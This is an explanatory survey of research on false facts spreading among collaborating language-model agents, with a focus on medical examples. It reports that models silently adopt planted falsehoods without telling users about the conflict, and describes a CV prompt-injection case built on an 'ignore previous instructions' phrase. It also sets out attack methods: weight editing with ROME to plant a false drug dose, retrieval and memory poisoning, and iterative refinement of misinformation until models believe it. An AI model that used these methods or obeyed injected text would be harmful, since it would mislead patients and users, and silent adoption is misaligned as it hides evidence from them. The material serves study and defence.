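# How False Facts Enter and Spread Among Collaborating Language Model Agents

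## How language models store facts and how agents exchange them

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict and produce text from very large amounts of it. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it a role, a task and the ability to send messages or use tools. Several agents that exchange messages to reach a shared or negotiated result form a multi-agent system. Such systems already write software and do research on the web, and experimental ones discuss patients. Because the agents read each other's messages, a false statement by one can end up in an answer backed by the whole group. It can also stay in the group's records after that agent has left.

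*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on altered agents, meaning agents whose weights an attacker has changed to hold a chosen false fact. It introduces them with the example of a team of medical agents from different fields that has to write a diagnostic report. Before the team meets, an attacker alters one agent to hold a false medical fact. Without being told to lie, that agent states the false fact as it would any other and gives reasons for it, and the others build on it until the report contains it too. The false fact could be a dose. A patient who takes twice the daily maximum of 4,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) on a model's advice risks liver damage, a danger that *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024)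 describes.

### Stored knowledge, context and conflict

Ju and colleagues write a fact as a triple, t = (s, r, o), of subject, relation and object. Here the subject is acetaminophen, the relation is "has the maximum daily dose" and the object is 4,000 mg. Replacing the object with 8,000 mg (o*) gives a false fact, t* = (s, r, o*). Many falsehoods do not fit this scheme, such as a misread scan or a rumour about a rival's plans, but it lets an experimenter ask the same question before and after an intervention and compare the objects in the answers.

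A language model stores facts in its weights rather than in a list of triples. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network gives high probability to the words that tend to follow a given text. If the training text often paired acetaminophen with 4,000 mg, the network will tend to complete a sentence about the drug's maximum dose with that figure. The facts a model can recall this way are its stored knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge because the weights are also called parameters.

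Researchers are less certain where in the network a fact is stored. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which lets the network draw on particular earlier parts of the text, and a small feed-forward network. Under what Ju and colleagues call the knowledge locality hypothesis, one layer of the feed-forward network maps the subject to a "key" vector, and the next maps that key to a "value" vector, which encodes the object. If this is roughly right, an attacker can alter a single layer to change one fact while leaving nearly everything else intact. The attacks by Ju and colleagues and by Han and colleagues both rely on this assumption.

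A model also answers from its context, which is all the text it is given at the time: the question, the developer's instructions, documents, saved notes and other agents' messages. The model receives this material as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label part of the context as a trusted guideline and another part as a stranger's web page, but the labels are also text.

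Much of the context comes from retrieval. A developer splits a collection of documents into chunks and computes for each chunk a vector that reflects its meaning. When a question arrives, the system finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the context, and the model writes its answer from the question and the chunks. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is meant to make up for stored knowledge that is missing, mistaken or out of date. The collection can consist of the agents' own past conversations, as Ju and colleagues explain.

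A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts a model's stored knowledge. Researchers create such conflicts on purpose. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes a method by Longpre and colleagues that takes a question whose answer is a name, finds the document that supports the answer, and replaces the name throughout the document with another. A model that has learned the true answer then receives a fluent document that gives a different one.

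Neither a model's stored knowledge nor the text it reads is always the better source. Stored knowledge goes out of date, and it would be dangerous for a model to ignore a newly lowered dose limit because it had learned the old one, or to accept any figure it read. *Task Matters* (2025) rejects both blind adherence to the context and exclusive trust in stored knowledge, and argues for mechanisms that balance the two while the model is answering. The right choice also depends on the task. A model should repeat a forged leaflet's figure when summarising the leaflet, but not when advising a patient.

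Researchers often write that an agent "believes" a claim. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a belief in engineering terms as a commitment that the system stores and updates, and that influences its later actions. Used this way, the word implies nothing about an inner life.

### How agents work together

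Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, a survey of the field, reduce an agent to a function:

y = m(o, e, x)

The model m, which includes the agent's standing instructions, takes an objective o, the surrounding context e and an input x, and produces an output y. In a group, one agent's y becomes part of another agent's e or x. The receiving model can work correctly and still produce a false y because the text it received contained a falsehood.

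Most groups of agents divide the work by role. In the software development systems ChatDev and MetaGPT, agents act as project managers and engineers. MetaGPT passes the work from one role to the next, and each agent's instructions include standard operating procedures. Medical systems imitate a hospital consultation. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which specialist agents give their opinions and review one another's, and a synthesising agent merges the opinions into one answer. Some systems repeat this process for several rounds.

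Messages between agents can take different paths. In the chat room that Ju and colleagues built, every agent sees every message. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) describes a shared message pool, a central store through which agents communicate without taking turns. In Anthropic's coding tool, subagents mainly work apart and return a result to the agent that called them, while members of agent teams write to each other directly and share a task list. Agents may also share a memory, a store of notes or old conversations that remains after a session ends and supplies text for later ones.

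In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In some designs, two agents argue opposite sides and a third judges. A debate needs a stopping rule, and *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes the usual ones. Consensus can require agreement among 50% of the agents (majority), 66% (supermajority) or all of them (unanimity). In a vote, each agent may name a single answer, rank all the answers, approve as many as it likes, or distribute up to 25 points among them. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) covers other schemes that weight each vote by the agent's reported confidence, sometimes with a correction because language models tend to be overconfident.

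Counting rules take the agents' answers as given. If three agents out of five hold the 8,000 mg figure because they read it in the same message, a simple vote counts them as three supporters even though they share one source. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether independent evidence supports an apparent agreement. They warn that a coordinated group can manufacture agreement by repeating and rephrasing one claim through many channels.

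Tran and colleagues class negotiation as "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition in which agents with partly conflicting interests value what is at stake differently and trade concessions. Unlike a colleague on a diagnostic team, who has no evident reason to misstate a dose, a seller may well have a reason to misstate the condition of the goods, and the buyer may have no other source for that information.

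### Facts an agent cannot check

Agents are often designed to rely on one another. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models a hospital in which every agent knows the patient's age and main complaint, but only one has the medication list, another the laboratory results, and another the imaging. If the medication agent reports a drug that the patient never took, the imaging agent has no medication list to check. At best, it can notice that the report fits badly with the scan.

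Commercial systems divide information among agents because each agent's capacity is limited. Anthropic describes a research system in which a lead agent delegates parts of a question to specialised subagents that search in parallel. According to a passage from the company that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in June 2025, the subagents explore with their own context windows and then condense the most important material for the lead agent. This saves space, but it means the lead agent works from findings without the pages they came from. It could in principle open those pages itself, though it would be repeating work it had delegated.

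Ju and colleagues state that agents usually cannot validate what they learn from the rest of the community. An agent's stored knowledge can help it check a public fact such as a dose limit, but not a fact about a particular patient or this morning's price, because no training text contained it.

Repetition makes checking even harder. In the simulation by Ju and colleagues, each message carries its content, the sender's name and a time. Suppose the pharmacology agent states the wrong dose and the surgical agent repeats it. The second message carries the surgical agent's name, so unless that agent mentions where the figure came from, a reader sees two specialists in agreement. The reader lacks the claim's provenance, the record of where it first came from and who passed it on. Zhu and colleagues observe that provenance can fade each time a claim moves from one agent's response into another's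 context, and that later agents may then respond to the accumulated dialogue instead of the original case.

### Where a false fact gets in

A false fact can enter in four places: a model's weights, a retrieved document, saved memory, and a message from another agent.

An attacker who gains access to a model's weights can change what it recalls without planting a document. Han and colleagues note that hospitals that want to keep patient data in-house may download an open model from a public repository, adapt it and upload the result for others to use, so a tampered model can spread widely before anyone queries it. Weights also contain falsehoods that nobody planted. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce plausible errors because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

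Anyone who can publish a page or add a file to the collection can put text where the system will retrieve it, even without access to the model. The text may be a forgery or an old guideline that no one removed.

Saved memory can delay the effect of a false statement. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a network administration document stating that re-entering one's login details at a certain web address is standard procedure for staying connected. An agent reads the document during another task and stores the statement as network policy. When a user asks a related question in a later session, the agent retrieves the false policy from its own notes, without the source document. Honest mistakes can persist in the same way. Li and colleagues describe early errors that a system stores as assumptions and that later reappear as apparent corroboration.

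Messages from other agents can pass on a falsehood from any of these places, or introduce a new one. OWASP (2025), which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has separate classes for the poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, and failures that cascade through automated pipelines. One incident may involve several of these. For example, a false page enters one agent's context, the agent reports it, and a second agent saves the report.

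Zhu and colleagues report a case that involved no attacker. A team of agents had to answer a multiple-choice question about a pathology image. One agent chose the correct option, A, but misread the specimen label in the image as a "surgical clamp" and described the scene as a surgical exposure. The team took up this false description in its discussion, which led it to agree unanimously on B, the wrong answer.

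What an experiment can show depends on why the sending agent states a false fact. An altered agent holds the false fact in its weights. A misinformed agent follows its instructions honestly but has received false information, and a deceptive agent has the true information but has been instructed to mislead the others. All three may send the same sentence, but a misinformed agent that reads the correct record may then withdraw its claim, while a deceptive agent has reason to look for a better argument.

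A false fact can also remain in the record without affecting the current answer, which Wan and colleagues call an off-query failure. For example, a disaster-response team may correctly answer a question about the north side of a town but keep a false report about the east side in its shared notes, where it could affect a later answer.

### False claims and hidden instructions

Security researchers have extensively studied a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model is supposed to treat as data. David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so.

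*On Task, Off Track* (2026) states the rule that such an attack breaks. The task is the user's legitimate request together with the developer's instructions. Untrusted content that the model needs for the task, such as a retrieved page, may supply information and even guidance, but an instruction in that content has no authority to make the system depart from the task. A prompt injection is an instruction in the untrusted content, written by an attacker to cause such a departure.

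A false claim breaks no such rule. The user asks for the maximum dose, the page gives 8,000 mg, and the model uses the page as a source of information, as it should. A system that resisted every hidden instruction could still repeat the wrong dose. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) makes the same distinction with a passage that gives the wrong number of episodes for a television season. The passage contains no command or claim to special permission, and it is harmful only because it is false. A detector that looks for instructions in conflict with the user's request cannot check the episode count.

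The line between injection and false claims is not perfectly sharp. The false network policy is grammatically a statement, but its purpose is to get somebody to type a password into the wrong page. A workable test is what would make the text harmless. The problem is injection if the system could safely read the text as long as it didn't follow instructions in it, and a false claim if somebody has to find out whether the text is true.

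### Kinds of evidence

To test whether collaboration makes the problem worse, an experimenter has to compare a group with a single model that receives the same false fact, or compare groups that differ in one respect, such as the number of rounds. Researchers often measure the adoption rate, which is how often agents accept a claim made by another agent, but they define it in different ways. An agent that repeats a claim in conversation may still give its original answer when asked alone afterwards.

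| Method | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| False evidence given to a single model | When does a model give up a correct stored fact for what it reads? |
| Study of a model's internal computation | Which processes favour stored knowledge, and which favour the context? |
| Mathematical models of a group | Under what assumptions does a false belief die out, persist or take over? |
| Attacks on a group of agents | How far can a deliberately planted fact travel? |
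| Honest agents that read false information | Does a false fact spread when nobody intends it to? |
| Facts divided among agents | Can a group recover the truth when no member holds all of it? |
| Simulated negotiations and markets | What happens when an agent gains by misleading another? |
| Observation of AI systems in public use | Do such failures occur outside the laboratory? |
| Tests of defences | Which measures limit the spread, and at what cost? |

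## Experiments that give a single model false evidence

An agent reading a colleague's message is in much the same position as a model reading a retrieved document, so experiments with documents provide the baseline for any claim about groups. If a single model repeats a false dose from a leaflet most of the time, and a team repeats it too, working as a team has not necessarily made the error more likely.

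### Swapped names, written passages and altered figures

The early worry was that models ignored what they read. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, applied their name-swapping method to questions that a model could answer. In one altered passage the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, yet the model still answers "Germany" to the question of whom the US fought in the First World War. The team measured this with a memorisation ratio:

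M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original name and p_s is the share that give the substitute.

The models were versions of T5, an older language model, which the team trained further on questions and passages. One version, trained on the Natural Questions dataset, rarely gave the substitute name in more than half of its answers. Another, trained on news stories, gave the original name up to 75% of the time. Many of the remaining answers matched neither name.

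Much of this reliance on memorized answers came from the extra training. The ratio was 27% on new questions whose answers had also occurred in the Natural Questions training data, and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. When the team added passages with swapped names to the training data, the 27% fell to 1.9%. How closely a model follows its context thus depends partly on training, which developers can use to make it follow the context more or less closely.

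Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models could detect swapped names from the rest of the passage. If a passage calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, that detail points to Washington. So they had ChatGPT write a new passage for each false answer. Before that, they had each of eight models answer the questions from memory and explain its answers. They then showed each model its own explanation as evidence and dropped any question on which it changed its answer, since its knowledge was evidently not firm.

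The same models that had kept their answers against swapped names gave them up when they read the written passages. On a set of questions about named people, places and works, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when they read only two passages against the remembered answer. Adding one passage that supported the remembered answer raised the ratios to 30% and 50%, and adding two raised them to 63% and 75%. Some models' answers also depended heavily on the order of the passages. The ratio for Llama2-7B, a small open model, was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second.

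These ratios measure how firmly a model keeps an earlier answer, whether or not that answer is right. GPT-4 answered only 51% of those questions correctly from memory, so some of the passages that contradicted its answers were true.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated the two cases in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in each source document by graded amounts. Altered doses ranged from a tenth of the true figure to ten times as much. The name Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

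The paper's best-known finding, that models override their own correct answers more than 60% of the time, holds for only two of the six models, GPT-4o (61%) and GPT-3.5 (63%). Llama-3 did so in 53% of cases, Gemini 1.5 Flash in 49%, Claude Sonnet in 40% and Claude Opus in 31%. Models adopted an error less often when it was more extreme. Adoption also fell by up to 4.5 percentage points for each ten-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer. Adding four other documents alongside the altered one reduced GPT-4o's adoption from 58% to 38%.

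The text the models were reading can explain why the three sets of results differ. A passage with a swapped name still contains many clues to the original, which the T5 models had often seen in training. A passage written for the false answer contains no such clues. ClashEval falls in between, because its documents are genuine apart from one fact, but a page about a drug reads as smoothly with 45 mg as with 30 mg. For doses and news, GPT-4o also rewrote the excerpt to fit the new figure. Models answered from memory more often when the figure was absurd, much as they had with London and the Washington Monument.

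Wording affects how persuasive a false claim is, even when the claim comes with no evidence. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 open models 3,462 false statements, each worded in 19 ways. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language and appeals to authority persuaded the models more than other wordings did, while "My brother believes" and "might be" persuaded them less. Sentences beginning "Okay sweetie" were also among the most persuasive, which is harder to justify than doubting a claim because it comes from someone's brother.

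### MisBelief and the effect of polish

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept improving false text to see what happened, using a test called MisBelief. It starts from real news articles in eight fields, including health, technology and sports, which GPT-4.1 turns into false claims at three levels of difficulty. An easy claim openly contradicts the facts. A medium one mixes invented details into accurate context. A hard one stays close to the article but leaves something out or shifts the logic, so that the conclusion is wrong. There are 200 claims per level in each field, or 4,800 in total.

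GPT-4.1 also writes the evidence, in three roles. A planner drafts passages supporting the claim. A reviewer looks for anything that conflicts with common knowledge, and a refiner rewrites the passage to remove the conflict while keeping the false story. These last two steps then repeat. The evidence can be expert statements, anecdotes or supposed leaks, which a reader cannot refute from the text alone. Human experts judged 89.5% of it credible.

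The model under test then rates the claim from 1 ("strongly disbelieve") to 5 ("strongly believe"). These are the average scores for the hard claims:

| Model | No evidence | Planner's draft | After three rounds of refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
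| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues count these as seven models, although the last two rows are one model in two modes. Across all of them and all three levels, the score rose by an average of 93%. That percentage exaggerates the effect because the scale starts at 1, so a move from 1 to 2 counts as a doubling. The average rise was about 1.6 points out of a possible 4, which is still large. On the hard claims, every model moved from the disbelieving side of the scale to the believing side.

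The planner's drafts had almost no effect, and they made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. One round of refinement raised GPT-5's score to 3.57. The method also worked on false claims from 16 existing collections of real misinformation, where GPT-5's score rose from 1.65 to 3.14 after five rounds. GPT-5's final score on hard claims varied somewhat by subject, and was 3.21 for health and 4.08 for sports.

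The evidence affected advice as well as ratings. The team asked the models for advice on 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, with and without the false evidence. GPT-5 changed 29% of its recommendations and Qwen2.5-72B changed 38%, often from cautious to risky.

One weakness is that the design does not establish whether a model had already learned the true story. The claims come from news articles, and a model that has never encountered an event can only rely on the text it is given. Some of the rise may therefore be a reasonable response to apparently good journalism.

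Wan and colleagues' claim that larger models can be more susceptible is also weakly supported. Qwen2.5-72B ended 4.8% above Qwen2.5-32B, but it also started higher, and on hard claims it moved less (1.29 points against 1.79). Du and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues both found that larger models followed false context less than smaller ones. In the Longpre study, the memorisation ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest.

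### Whether reasoning makes a model easier to mislead

Qwen-turbo gave the false claims scores 23.1% higher when it wrote out intermediate reasoning steps before answering than when it did not. Wan and colleagues call this a "reasoning trap". They argue that reasoning models learn to build on the premises they receive, so they favour a coherent story over checking those premises against stored facts.

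The comparison is a fair one as far as it goes, but the study's category of reasoning models contains only Qwen-turbo. GPT-5 also reasons, though the study lists it under closed-source models, and on hard claims it ended below GPT-3.5-turbo, which does not. (It had started lower, and it rose further.)

Models also make the opposite error, rejecting false information they were told to use. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct entries in an answer key with wrong ones and asked models to grade answers by the key as given. Many models marked answers wrong even when they matched the key. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, the accuracy of Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. With reasoning on, it fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%.

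Both results would make sense if reasoning kept a model closer to the material it is given, which would hurt it in MisBelief but help it as a grader. However, two models from one family are limited evidence, and a third comparison, among the code auditors described below, suggests the opposite.

### Adopting a false claim without mentioning the conflict

The studies so far measured which answer a model gives. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the model tells the user that the document contradicts what it knows. Unlike MisBelief, it first checks that the model has that knowledge. The researchers drew 150 questions on psychology, economics and health from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept the 86 that could support a plausible falsehood and that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time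 without help. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

For each question, another model wrote a confident passage arguing for a wrong answer, without being told that the answer was wrong. The team turned this passage into a casual social media post, an encyclopaedia-style article and a formal paper. In one example, a man arrives at hospital with a stab wound to the chest and signs that fluid is compressing his heart. The right step is to drain the fluid from around the heart, but the false document recommends draining the space around the lungs and cites a trauma manual and a surgical journal.

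The first experiment used multiple-choice questions and only the encyclopaedia style. It added items from two older collections, one of them from Xie and colleagues. Each model gave a short justification before its answer. The models usually chose the false document's answer in every collection except FaithEval, whose evidence is openly counterfactual. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. The models were misled most often on the psychology questions, where they also mentioned a conflict least often.

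Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In silent adoption, the more common kind, the model gives the document's answer without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the conflict but still gives the document's answer. A user can follow up on a flagged conflict, but a silently adopted answer looks the same as a correct one.

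Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, while Claude mentioned conflicts far more often in the justification. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so users would not learn of a conflict mentioned only there. Another agent that received only the answer would not learn of it either.

Every model kept the correct answer more often when its justification mentioned the conflict. This doesn't prove that mentioning the conflict helped, since a clumsy falsehood is easier both to point out and to reject.

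In the second experiment, the models received the documents as part of a realistic request. A low-stakes request might ask for help with personal study notes on chest injuries, while a high-stakes one might ask for help updating an emergency department's protocol. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were less willing to do the task when the stakes were high. Sonnet refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models did, while GPT-5.4 usually did the work and corrected the false claim.

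The document's format mainly affected Sonnet, which complied less as the evidence became more formal. Across the models, responses to formal documents made it harder to tell which statements came from the document and which from the model. Plausibility had the clearest effect. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, which a user is also least likely to catch.

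Luo and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response had flagged a conflict, and the choice of judge can affect such results. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn true and false data into sentences, then had other models score how faithful the sentences were to the data. Kimi K3 scored the sentences from false data 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those from true data. For the same sentences, the gap was 0.18 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which agreed less well with human graders. Luo and colleagues' judge also occasionally found a conflict when the document was true, so the "third" in their study is best read as a rough figure.

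### When the model could have checked

A model that audits code can check claims against the code itself, whereas a model that reads about a news event may have no way to verify it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) uses this difference to study how models treat reports from static analysis tools, which examine a program without running it. Liu and Gao built such a tool for C and C++ and took pairs of real functions, one version with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The model received a function with the tool's notes and had to judge whether the function was vulnerable or safe. The study covers 916 pairs, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

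Some notes were false assurances, which stated that a missing safety check was present. For example, a note might say that line 12 checks a value when it only returns an error code. Others were false alarms, which denied that an existing check was present or worked. In both cases, the model could find the truth by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone could not explain a difference in results.

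The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms caused no similar drop. In deepseek-chat, they raised the share of repaired functions correctly called safe from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm directed the model to the right line, where it found the check.

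To make sure that this was more than a general readiness to call code safe or vulnerable, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

If models followed both kinds of note equally, A would be zero. It averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) over the seven further models, which had not been used before this prediction was fixed. The models accepted reassuring notes without checking them, but checked alarming ones. This is worrying for teams of agents, because agents can save work by trusting a colleague's report that something has been checked.

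The third comparison of reasoning on and off comes from the same study, which tested DeepSeek's flash model both without reasoning (deepseek-chat) and with it. With reasoning, the model found 87% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 90% when the assurances were false, so the assurances did not mislead it. But this version called most functions vulnerable whatever it read, so a false assurance had little chance of changing its answer. Together, the three comparisons don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models easier or harder to mislead.

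### When following the text is a mistake

Not every adopted claim is a failure. When Kochelka and colleagues asked for a sentence from data that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout made its mistake by writing 1620, the true year. Where the user does want the truth, the right response depends on how the text came to exist, and Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | claim true) / P(text | claim false)

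Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds a document that supports it. If such a document is nine times as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when it is false, the new odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, and the probability is 50%. This is the correct response, although such a large jump looks like gullibility from outside. But if anybody can produce an equally good document for a falsehood just as easily, the document is equally likely to turn up whether the claim is true or false, and the odds stay at 1 to 9 however well it reads.

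MisBelief's refined passages belong to the second case. The planner's draft and the third revision support the same false claim, and the revision adds polish but no information about the world. A reader who knew this would give both the same weight, but GPT-5's average score on hard claims was 1.72 with the draft and 3.91 with the revision. Nobody told the models where the passages came from, though, and in ordinary documents careful writing probably does accompany true claims more often than false ones. These experiments do not establish how much more often, and the difference will change as convincing fabrications become easier to produce. Deceptive Intent Shielding, the defence that Wan and colleagues propose, in effect lowers the ratio by placing a warning about the evidence's purpose before the evidence.

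Too much suspicion also causes errors. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 47% of questions correctly from memory and 94% with the correct document. When only the document was right, it followed the document 90% of the time, and when only its memory was right, it kept to memory 33% of the time. By these figures, when exactly one of the two is right, GPT-4o does better than a rule of always copying the document only if memory is the correct source in more than about 23% of cases, and better than a rule of always trusting memory only if that share is below about 57%. Wu and colleagues say that their collection contains more errors than a model would meet in ordinary use, so a model with a high adoption rate there could still perform well elsewhere.

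Two of the findings are hard to excuse, whatever we assume about how reliable the sources are. The code auditors didn't need to estimate how often the tool was right, because they could have checked the function itself. And a model that has good grounds for one answer but reads a respectable document supporting another may well end up near even odds, but it should then tell the user about both answers rather than silently adopt one and present it as if there were no evidence against it.

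## Studies of the inside of models: what decides between memory and context

The experiments with false documents recorded what models answered, but not how they arrived at their answers. To study that, researchers switch off one component of a model or replace its output, then check whether the answer changes. This requires full access to the model, so the evidence comes from open models, most with fewer than 15 billion weights.

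### Where a model recalls a fact

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which every block of the network updates:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention layer in each block has several heads. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies a mixture of their information to the current one. The feed-forward layers work on one token's vector at a time. Since the model predicts the next word from the last token's vector, anything it recalls about a subject named earlier has to reach that vector through attention.

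Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the point at which GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They first ran the model normally and recorded every vector. In a second run they added random noise to the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In a third they kept the noise but restored a single vector from the first run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that vector carried information about the fact.

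Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in a middle block, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward layers mattered much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers add what the model has learned about a subject as soon as its name is complete, and that attention in later blocks carries this to the end of the sentence.

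### Changing one fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues used the key-and-value view of feed-forward layers to build an editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME). To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, they first compute the Space Needle's key, a vector k. They run the name through the model after each of 50 short random texts and average the activity inside the feed-forward layers of one middle block.

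Next they search for a new value, v, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when they substitute it for the feed-forward output at the end of the subject's name. A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the location the model gives for the building but not its description of what the building is.

The last step changes the weight matrix W that turns keys into values:

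Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises which keys occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. For another subject with key k′, the output shifts by r(v − Wk), where r = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k, so a subject with an r of 0.1 receives a tenth of the change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) points out that the added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector, and that this unusually simple structure can help identify the edited block.

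Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the question. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary further training on the false statement also made the false answer more probable every time, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

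An edited model also makes up details to match the false fact. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. An agent altered this way could therefore support its false fact with reasons that no attacker wrote.

ROME changes a fact in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle. Meng and colleagues also did not study numerical knowledge, so their results don't establish how well ROME would change a drug dose.

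### What a successful edit proves

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether ROME works because it changes the place where the model keeps a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They traced each fact as Meng and colleagues had done, edited it in various blocks, and checked whether edits worked better where the tracing had found the fact.

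Edits did not work better in the blocks where tracing had found more of the fact. In the block that ROME edits by default, success was slightly lower for facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other blocks the correlation was close to zero. The choice of block explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked very well in every block tested except the last, including blocks where tracing had found little of the fact.

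A successful edit thus proves that changing one matrix is enough to change the answer, but not that the old fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues suggest that information accumulates over many blocks and that a strong change in one can override what the others contribute. They don't reject the tracing results, but think they answer a different question: where information about the fact is present while the model runs.

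### Memory heads and context heads

ROME changes a model's memory, whereas in a knowledge conflict the memory stays the same and competes with a false statement in the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied this competition using prompts with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same country's capital. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with every other capital, which gave 62,992 prompts.

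Because every head adds its output to the running vector, Yu and colleagues could calculate how much each one raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London". They called the heads that favoured the remembered answer "memory heads" and those that favoured the answer in the prompt "in-context heads" (others say "context heads"). In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, one memory head stood out. They multiplied its output by −0.7, which both weakened and reversed its contribution. On 100 prompts that the model had answered from memory, this changed 86% of the answers to the false city.

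Those 100 prompts had also been used to choose the multiplier. On the full set, the share of false answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%. The opposite change was much harder to produce. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%. The head mainly promoted geographical words, and the same adjustment failed on CounterFact, which covers a wider range of subjects.

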